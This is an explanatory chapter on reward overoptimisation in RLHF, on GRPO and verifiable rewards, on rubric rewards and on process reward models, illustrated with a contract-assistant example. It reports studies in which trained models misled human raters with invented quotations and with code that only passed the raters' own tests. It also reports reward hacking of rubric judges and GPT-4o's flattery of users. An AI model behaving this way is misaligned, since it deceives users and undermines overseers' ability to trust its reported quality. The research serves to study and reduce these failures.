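### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall on its own. Suppose each proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better, because noise accounts for half of its lead. An answer that scores 4 points above average is 2 points better on average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but doesn't fall.

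Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. A pattern that holds for ordinary answers, such as a link between length and quality, may not hold for extreme ones. This is also why the number of comparisons matters, since a larger set covers more kinds of answer.

Aouad and colleagues worked out how much the number matters. Each comparison involves two answers, so M comparisons can't do more than identify the best of 2M. The best of many draws from a normal distribution improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. If K is the limit on the KL divergence, the possible gain in quality is therefore roughly proportional to

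√min(log M, K)

They tested this with a 70-billion-weight gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Extra comparisons help, but with rapidly diminishing returns. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 10.3 to 12.6, which lets the trainer allow about 2.3 more units of KL divergence but increases the possible gain in quality by only about 11%.

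### What a simulated judge leaves out

A simulated judge can label hundreds of thousands of answers consistently, which makes it possible to measure whole curves. The curves show what happens when a policy trains against an imperfect copy of the judge, but not what happens when the judge itself is wrong, because the experiment defines the gold score as the truth. Real raters get tired, miss errors and like confident prose. Gao and colleagues name this missing source of error as the main limitation of their work. They also warn that the gold and proxy models may make similar mistakes, so the numbers might not apply to human judges.

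### When people approve of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human raters on two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. The 35 people who judged the arguments had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts.

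The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs in a pilot study. The table compares the models before and after RLHF:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
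|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. One program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they weren't being careless.

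There are serious doubts about how typical this training was. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the code cut the passages to about 480 tokens, so that in about 87% of cases the policy couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut short.

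Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward. They used a newer model, let it reason before answering and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings.

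The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, and better evidence of what can happen when the reward model isn't given the facts. The human raters had the passage in front of them and still accepted far more wrong answers after the model was trained. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, correctness improved and the model misled people much less often. For the contract assistant, the reward model should get the lease and its amendments along with each draft.

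### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem affected ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the product's main model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked helpful when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It thinks users' ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

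OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault that those ratings had helped cause.

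OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version of the model. It added tests for flattery to its release process and said that behaviour problems could now block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early.

This is a company's account of its own mistake. It includes no training curves or separate tests of each change, so it doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The flattery also seems to have come partly from a badly chosen goal, since a user's approval of one reply is a poor measure of good advice.

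### Preference and rubric rewards in 2026

Preference rewards are still unsafe to optimise for long, even with newer models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model for clinical counselling, using a reward model built from psychologists' preferences. The reward rose throughout, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.39. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay". A second policy, trained to write stories, ended up using the word "galactic" in almost all of them, whatever the prompt.

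Many developers now use rubrics instead. A rubric is a list of criteria, and a judge model checks which ones an answer meets. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that meeting easy criteria can then make up for missing a crucial one. Suppose the correct notice period is worth 4 points and six easy criteria, such as naming the parties, are worth 1 each. A draft with the wrong notice period that meets all the easy criteria gets 6 out of 10. A draft with the right period that meets only one easy criterion gets 5.

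*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates mistakes by the judge from faults in the rubric. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different developers then checked the judges' decisions. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the judge said the model had newly met and measured the share that all three checkers rejected.

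With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. About a third of the errors involved two-part criteria where the answer met only one part. For instance, a judge might accept a draft that cites only clause 14.2 when the criterion requires both the clause and the amendment.

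Even accurate judging didn't guarantee better answers. For the medical model trained with the stronger judge, three checker models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. When they compared overall quality without it, they preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues think this imbalance explains the result, but did not test that by changing the weights. Doctors might also have judged the answers differently from the checker models.

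In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a decline like the one in Gao and colleagues' curves. They trained a policy on medical rubrics with a weaker judge and tested it on other medical questions with a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge couldn't explain why one score fell while the other rose.

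In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge, which let them identify when a policy began to exploit those biases. Policies can also exploit models that score individual reasoning steps.

### How well the remedies work

Researchers have tried limiting how far the policy moves, improving the reward, and changing the reward during training. The results below come from different tasks and scales, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable.

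| Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|
| KL penalty | No better gold score at a given KL divergence; it acted like stopping early (Gao and colleagues) |
| Several reward models combined (an ensemble) | Less reward hacking, but not none |
| Retraining the reward model on 15,000 new pairs | Benchmark score still peaked and then fell (Baldo and colleagues) |
| Updating the reward model on the policy's latest answers | AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 54.2% instead of 51.7% (Wang and colleagues, in *The Flip Side of RLHF*) |
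| Penalties added during training | Late counselling score of 3.84 instead of 3.39; late story score of 60.8 instead of 56.0 (Baldo and colleagues) |
| Leaving out about half the rubric at random | Late medical score of 30.1% instead of 28.2%; late science score of 57.4% instead of 50.4% (Yang and colleagues) |
| A stronger rubric judge | Checkers rejected 15–21% of newly credited medical criteria, against 39–65% with the weak judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) |

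A KL penalty slows the policy's drift from the initial model, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty allowed a higher proxy score at the same KL divergence without raising the gold score, though they caution that this result may depend on their training settings. A limit on KL divergence is still useful if the trainer can set it near the point where the gold score peaks, and Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests raising the limit only slowly as comparisons accumulate.

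An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models or takes the lowest, so that a policy gains less from exploiting a flaw in just one of them. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. One likely reason is that the reward models share training data. If the lawyers' comparisons favour drafts with more citations, five reward models trained on them will probably all give such drafts higher scores.

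Fresh labels should help more, because they cover the answers that the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues used their formula to calculate that splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by b d log k, but they did not test this. In Baldo and colleagues' experiment, retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs (78.5% before and 78.6% after), and the policy then exploited mostly different weaknesses. But a program had assembled the new pairs from penalty checks and the old reward model's scores, so the experiment provides little evidence about what new comparisons by psychologists would have achieved.

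The penalties worked better in the same study. Every five training steps, a separate model read 32 of the policy's answers, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to score highly, and wrote a penalty for any new one. A judge then subtracted half a point whenever an answer showed a listed habit. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured this method, but a different grader found a similar advantage (4.05 against 3.59). Penalties can only target habits that have already appeared, and the judge has to check every answer.

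Leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each step prevents the policy from earning the same easy points every time. This slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the policy trained with this remedy scored 57.4% late in training, while the policy trained without it had peaked at 67.5%. Stopping at that peak would therefore have helped more, but finding it required a judge that cost about 20 times as much as the one used for training.

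Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that is easier to obtain. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those answers were without the rubric. This gap shrank while the policy was improving, and in every run it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the three checkers' score. The weak judges' own scores did not indicate when that peak had been reached.

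For the contract assistant, the company could set aside about a hundred questions whose answers its lawyers have checked against the contracts, and never train on them. It could test each saved version of the assistant on these questions and keep the best. Repeatedly choosing versions this way can slowly overfit even this set, so a second set, used only once before release, would give a fairer estimate of how well the assistant works.

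## Outcome rewards: checkable answers and expert rubrics

With enough questions whose answers the lawyers have already checked, developers can use those answers to reward the model in training as well as to test it. Once someone has established that the notice period is ninety days, a program can mark thousands of attempts against that answer, without a reward model to predict what a lawyer would prefer. This is outcome supervision, meaning feedback on only the final answer or finished product.

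### Who or what checks the answer

A verifiable reward is one that a program computes, and training on it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In mathematics the program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and in coding it runs tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people are still involved, because someone supplied the answer key or the tests. But they do this work once per question instead of once per attempt.

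A program that looks for "ninety days" and "14.2" takes very little compute. But it would reject "90 days" unless its writer had allowed for that form, and it would accept "the ninety days in clause 14.2 do not apply here".

Longer answers need a looser comparison with a reference answer. In *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) tried two kinds. The first rewarded a draft for its similarity to the reference, measured with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The second used a judge model with 72 billion weights to check whether the draft covered the reference answer and whether the two contradicted each other. Training took 104 GPU-hours (about $85) with the embedding model and 264 GPU-hours (about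 $216) with the judge.

Similarity to the right answer rose with the quality of the draft on questions of general commercial law, but the two were almost unrelated on complex tax rulings. A draft can give the wrong notice period and still share nearly all its wording with the right answer.

When a task has no single right answer, a judge model can score the draft against a rubric. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* describes a commercial service that supports both code graders and language-model graders. However, OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer accepts new users, so a company starting now would need another service or a model with downloadable weights.

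### GRPO step by step

Whatever does the checking, the reward usually goes into the same algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It replaces PPO's value network with a simple comparison between attempts at the same question:

1. The policy writes a group of G attempts at one question.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward, r.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each r and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage: A = (r − mean) / std.
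4. The update raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, with the same clipping as in PPO.
5. A KL penalty in the objective discourages drift from the reference model.

Suppose the contract assistant makes four attempts at the lease question and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58.

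With larger groups, the size of the push depends heavily on how many attempts succeed:

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt | Sum of all 16, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 13.9 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 16 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 7.7 |
| 16 | 0 | none to punish | 0 |

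If only one attempt in a group succeeds, it is strongly reinforced, which helps the policy learn from lucky successes. But if all the rewards are equal, because every attempt failed or every attempt succeeded, each reward equals the mean. Every advantage is then 0, and only the KL penalty still acts on the policy. The standard deviation is also 0, so trainers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

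This means that training on very hard questions takes a lot of compute. If the policy succeeds 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing a success. At 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%, so the trainer must run more than sixty groups on average, or about a thousand attempts, to get one group the policy can learn from.

Dropping the value network saves memory but isn't always better. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic or Not to Critic*, compared GRPO and PPO in more than 1,200 training runs at Scale AI. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. For agents working at a command line, PPO led with 128 attempts per update and the two were level by 2,048, though there was only one run per setting. The researchers attribute this pattern to noise in each update, which both a value network and a larger batch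 reduce. With enough attempts the noise no longer matters much, but any error in the value network's estimates remains. A company that can run only small batches of long tasks may therefore do better with PPO.

### DeepSeek-R1 and what followed

The Chinese company DeepSeek made this kind of training standard when it released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two models in *DeepSeek-R1*. They trained one of them, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a base model, without SFT. The reward gave equal weight to reaching a correct answer in mathematics, coding or logic and to putting the reasoning between the required markers. They didn't use reward models to score answers or steps in these tasks, because the policy could learn to exploit them.

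Each update used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 updates. R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The attempts grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model more often checked earlier steps or tried another method. Nobody had written examples of this behaviour for the training, although the base model's pretraining text included a good deal of mathematical reasoning.

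R1-Zero was hard to read, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix this, and the scores after each stage show what the fix cost:

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
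| R1 Dev1 | SFT on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on reasoning and general tasks | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on both | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Training on the first, small SFT set made the model much better at following instructions but left its AIME score 19 points below R1-Zero's, most of which reinforcement learning then recovered. The finished R1 still scored below R1-Zero on the science questions and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). Reinforcement learning on reasoning did little for general helpfulness, adding under 6 points on AlpacaEval. The first SFT set and the last stage, which also used reward models, each added about 25 points. DeepSeek used the reward models only in the final 400 of the last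 stage's 1,700 updates, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

DeepSeek had not yet applied the method much to software engineering because checking an attempt took too long. Developers have since built systems to do this. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes training across about a million environments, simulated workplaces with their own tools and checks. He estimates that, on balance, reinforcement learning now uses more computing than pretraining. One model, Beam, was pretrained for under four weeks on 6,144 chips, then trained with reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 chips, during which it made more than 100 million attempts.

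In such environments, the policy doesn't cause every failed attempt. A search tool may be down, or a test may be wrong. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes a design that sorts failures before each update. The policy learns from its own errors, the trainer ignores failures caused by the environment, and samples affected by a checker fault are left out of training. The contract assistant would need its failures sorted in the same way. If the company's search system fails to return the amendment, penalizing the assistant for saying "sixty days" would teach it little about reading contracts.

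### Does the training add ability?

The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% has two possible explanations. R1-Zero may have learned to solve problems that the base model could not, or it may more reliably find solutions that the base model found only occasionally. Verma takes the second view and calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source". DeepSeek also leans towards this view, crediting pretraining on mathematics and code with enabling the base model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning can then pick out.

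Average accuracy can't distinguish between the two explanations, so researchers also measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When k = 1, pass@k is the average accuracy.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one of them 10% of the time and the other 1% of the time, while the trained model solves the easier one 90% of the time and the harder one never:

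| | Average accuracy (pass@1) | At least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful, and yet it has lost the ability to solve one of the problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern when they compared real models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models led at k = 1, but the untrained ones overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the untrained model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at k = 128. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions could extend the range of problems a model solved.

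Luck explains little of the result on GSM8K, although a model given enough attempts will sometimes guess the right number. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in that benchmark. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model did for 23 of 25. Lucky answers are even less likely in coding, since a guess will hardly ever pass every test.

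The way GRPO handles failure may explain the pattern. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems a model never solves produce groups with equal rewards. Training also concentrates probability on solutions that already work, so rare ones can disappear.

Cai and colleagues then tried to get past this limit. They had five models with 7 or 8 billion weights attempt each training problem 256 times, to find the problems they rarely or never solved. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near this boundary, ran a little SFT on a stronger model's solutions to them, and continued with ordinary GRPO. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas with GRPO alone it fell by 0.5. The experiment confirms that outcome rewards alone did not extend these models' range, and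 it suggests that a few dozen well-chosen examples can. But it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the examples and how much from the reinforcement learning that followed.

Other researchers are more optimistic. Cai and colleagues cite studies in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve, and others in which researchers found improvements when they judged the reasoning as well as the answer. Yue and colleagues tested public models with at most 32 billion weights, and suggested that more training and interaction with an environment might change the result. Their findings are good evidence about modest training runs on mathematics and code, but much weaker evidence about a run with 100 million attempts at varied tasks.

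The dispute matters less for most applications than it seems to. A lawyer won't read 256 drafts to find the one that mentions the amendment, so raising the success rate from 10% to 90% is useful even if the assistant learns nothing new. Pass@k matters when the assistant never gets a kind of question right, because more attempts are then unlikely to help.

### Rubrics for work without a checkable answer

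A program can't check a memo on whether to renew a warehouse lease against a single correct answer, but a lawyer could list what a good memo must contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned such lists, called rubrics, into rewards for medical and scientific questions. A strong language model, rather than experts, wrote a separate rubric for each question, guided by a reference answer, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

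The researchers combined the criteria in two ways. In one, a judge model decided whether the answer met each criterion, and a formula added up the weights of those it met. In the other, the judge saw the whole list and gave one overall score. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, and the overall score worked best. On health questions, the trained model scored more than 25% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with a judge that had no rubric. However, nobody can see which criteria produced an overall score, so the judge's mistakes are harder to find.

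The health questions came from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians who had practised in 60 countries, 262 in all, wrote the criteria for its 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, so an answer can lose points for something harmful. An answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total.

The same rule would work for contracts. Suppose a draft earns 8 points for the correct notice period, 5 for citing the amendment and 2 for plain wording, and loses 8 for inventing a clause. A draft that did all four would score (8 + 5 + 2 − 8) / 15, or 47%. Without the negative criterion, it would score 100%.

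OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to judge whether answers met the criteria, and compared its verdicts with those of physicians on criteria that several physicians had approved. OpenAI measured agreement with macro F1, which gives the "met" and "not met" categories equal weight even when one is more common. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and guessing scores about 0.5. The physicians also disagreed with each other, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them better than the average physician did in five of the seven areas tested.

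A judge of this quality is good enough to compare models' average scores over thousands of criteria. Using it as a reward is riskier, because OpenAI measured the agreement on ordinary answers, not on answers from a policy trained against the judge. A company that uses rubrics should therefore have its lawyers recheck a sample of verdicts during training, not only at the start.

### When reinforcement learning adds something after SFT

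SFT often has to come first so that some attempts earn a reward. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on code and tool use could hardly proceed without it. But SFT isn't always necessary. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to unfinished versions of a model from several points in pretraining. This worked from very early on and often matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The choice of pretraining data mattered more than model size.

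Once a company has an SFT model, it has to decide whether further training is worth the money. Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* (August 2026) found that headroom, meaning how far the model is from a perfect score, is not enough on its own to decide this. The finding comes from a controlled comparison on public data, with tasks that call for structured output.

One reason is the arithmetic of GRPO. Two assistants might both get 50% of lease questions right. The first has a 50% chance of getting each question right, so nearly every group of its answers contains both successes and failures. The second always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. It has as much room to improve as the first, but the rewards within each group are equal, so GRPO can't improve it.

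*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a diagnostic assistant whose SFT data deliberately contained few high-risk cases. It performed well overall but poorly on those cases. The paper warns that reinforcement learning may not favour the missing behaviour even when the policy occasionally produces it. Rare cases contribute little to the average reward, so a company should probably make them more common in the training questions than they are in its users' questions. The paper also notes that reinforcement learning may add little to an SFT model trained on well-chosen examples.

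The way a company does SFT also affects how much the model later gains from reinforcement learning, and the model with the best SFT score is not always the best starting point. *PriFT* (2026) compared several versions of SFT. One version, which reweighted the data during training, produced a better SFT model than the standard method. But that model then improved less with reinforcement learning, especially on pass@16, probably because it had concentrated on too narrow a range of solutions.

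Reinforcement learning also helps more when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, found most support for this explanation of why reinforcement learning can beat training on fixed data. A simple checker is relatively easy to learn, and it narrows the policy's search to behaviours that satisfy it. Legal citation is a promising case because checking a citation against a contract is much easier than finding the right clause.

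The Thai legal study tested it directly. Akarajaradwong and colleagues took three versions of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, two of them with extra pretraining on Thai. Each received a question and ten sections of law from a search system. The reward covered the required format, whether the cited sections were among those supplied, and how well they matched the correct ones. It also included one of the two comparisons with a reference answer. Citations count on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and unnecessary ones. The overall score averages this with two judgements of the answer's content. These are the averages for the three models:

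| Training | Commercial law: citations | Commercial law: overall | Tax law: citations | Tax law: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| SFT | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| GRPO, embedding comparison | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| GRPO, judge comparison | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

All the training questions were about commercial law, and on that subject GRPO clearly beat SFT. The largest overall gain, for one of the Thai-adapted models, was 31% over the original model and about 14% over SFT. On tax law, SFT made citations worse, while GRPO improved them slightly on average, helping both Thai-adapted models but harming the ordinary Qwen model. Akarajaradwong and colleagues think GRPO mainly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and that the ordinary model had fewer of these to begin with.

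In a test with one of the models, rewarding citations alone improved citations on commercial law but made the content of the answers slightly worse than before training. It also lowered the citation score on tax law. The search system limited citation scores too, because a model can't cite a section it never receives. On tax law, even perfect use of the search results would have given a citation score of only about 0.48.

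This study compares GRPO with SFT, both starting from models that already followed instructions. It doesn't test GRPO after SFT on the same legal data, which is the choice the contract company faces. The company could learn more from a small trial in which its SFT model answers a few hundred checked questions 16 times each. Questions that the model answers correctly on some attempts but not others are suitable for GRPO. If the model fails every attempt at questions about amendments, the lawyers should first check that the search system finds the amendments, and then write some examples.

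## Process supervision: how steps are labelled and scored

Process supervision gives feedback on each step of an assistant's work, usually through a model that has learned to predict whether a step is correct. This can catch mistakes that don't show in the final answer. For example, a program that only looks for "ninety days" and "14.2" in a contract assistant's answer will pass it even if the assistant copied the number from the wrong clause. To catch that mistake, someone has to check how the assistant reached its answer.

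### Steps, step labels and process reward models

A step is one move in a written solution that a reader can judge from the question and the text before it. In mathematics it might be a line of algebra, and for an agent it is usually one message or action, such as a search. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) treats individual items in a doctor's note, such as a treatment or a referral, as steps.

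Trainers usually treat a line break as the end of a step, but this can be unreliable. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, found that some solutions had a break after every fragment while others put several steps in one paragraph. They had another language model divide the solutions again and discarded any whose final answer changed.

A step label records a judgement of one step. A process reward model (PRM) reads the question and the solution so far, and gives each step a probability r of being correct. If y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, training lowers this loss:

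L = −Σ [y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

Suppose the assistant answers the question about the warehouse lease in four steps:

| Step | Label | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| The warehouse lease is the relevant contract | Correct | 0.98 |
| Clause 14.2 originally required sixty days' notice | Correct | 0.95 |
| No later document changes clause 14.2 | Wrong | 0.40 |
| The notice period is therefore sixty days | Follows from the mistake | 0.97 |

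The first three steps add 0.02, 0.05 and 0.51 to the loss, so training mostly lowers the score of the claim about later documents. Many trainers leave out every step after the first mistake.

Process supervision judges the individual steps of a model's own reasoning, so asking a model to reason aloud is not enough if nobody judges the steps. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning, but its rewards depended only on the answer and the format. Fine-tuning on worked solutions is also different, because it gives the model no feedback on its own wrong steps.

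### Cases that test the definition

Some steps are hard to label because they are true but useless. For example, the assistant might write that a lease is an agreement between a landlord and a tenant. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) handles such steps with three labels. A step is neutral if it is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, positive if it also moves the solution forward, and negative otherwise. *VersaPRM* (2025) has a similar middle category, called "OK", for redundant remarks.

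A mistake that the model later corrects is harder to label. Suppose the assistant settles on sixty days, then finds the amendment and changes its answer to ninety. Under *VersaPRM*'s criteria, a step that corrects an earlier mistake can count as good. *AutoPRM* (2024) is stricter. Its annotators find the first significant error, and every later step counts as incorrect. The correction would then be labelled incorrect, even though the company wants the assistant to make it. In most of Lightman and colleagues' data, labelling stopped at the first negative step, so a correction got no label at all. This is a limitation for newer models, which often revise their work.

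The assistant might also reason correctly from a wrong premise. If the lease ends on 31 December and the assistant takes the notice period to be sixty days instead of ninety, it can count back correctly to 1 November and still get the wrong deadline. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of such steps debatable, so they ask only for the earliest error. This avoids the dispute but gives no information about the steps after that error.

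Sometimes the error is a missing step. If the contract assistant never mentions amendments, each sentence it writes about the original clause may still be true. Zheng and colleagues count a missing condition or justification as an error when it affects the solution. The clinical-note model has a separate completeness score, which was only 0.11 for a treatment plan that left out an MRI scan. The contract assistant would need a similar measure for searches it should have made but didn't.

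### The founding experiment: PRM800K

OpenAI released Lightman and colleagues' work in May 2023. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found that feedback on steps and feedback on answers gave similar results on school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. They fine-tuned the base version of GPT-4 to write solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, with one step per line.

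People then labelled the steps. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one method. Before starting the main phase, each labeller had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a set of 30 questions. The researchers kept mixing in such questions later and removed labellers whose work got worse.

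In a short first phase, labellers rated several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow, and solutions often stalled because the steps were sensible but made no progress. For the remaining 95% of the data, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

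The researchers chose most of these solutions by active selection. Labelling obviously bad solutions does little to improve a PRM, so they looked for solutions that the current PRM scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, which meant it had misscored at least one step in each. They retrained the PRM on the new labels and repeated the process over ten rounds. Only 13% of the solutions from this phase reached the right answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct.

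To test the PRM, the researchers sampled up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and kept the one it scored highest. They did the same with an outcome reward model, trained to predict whether the final answer was right. They used majority voting, which takes the most common answer, as a baseline.

| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
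| Majority voting | 69.6% |

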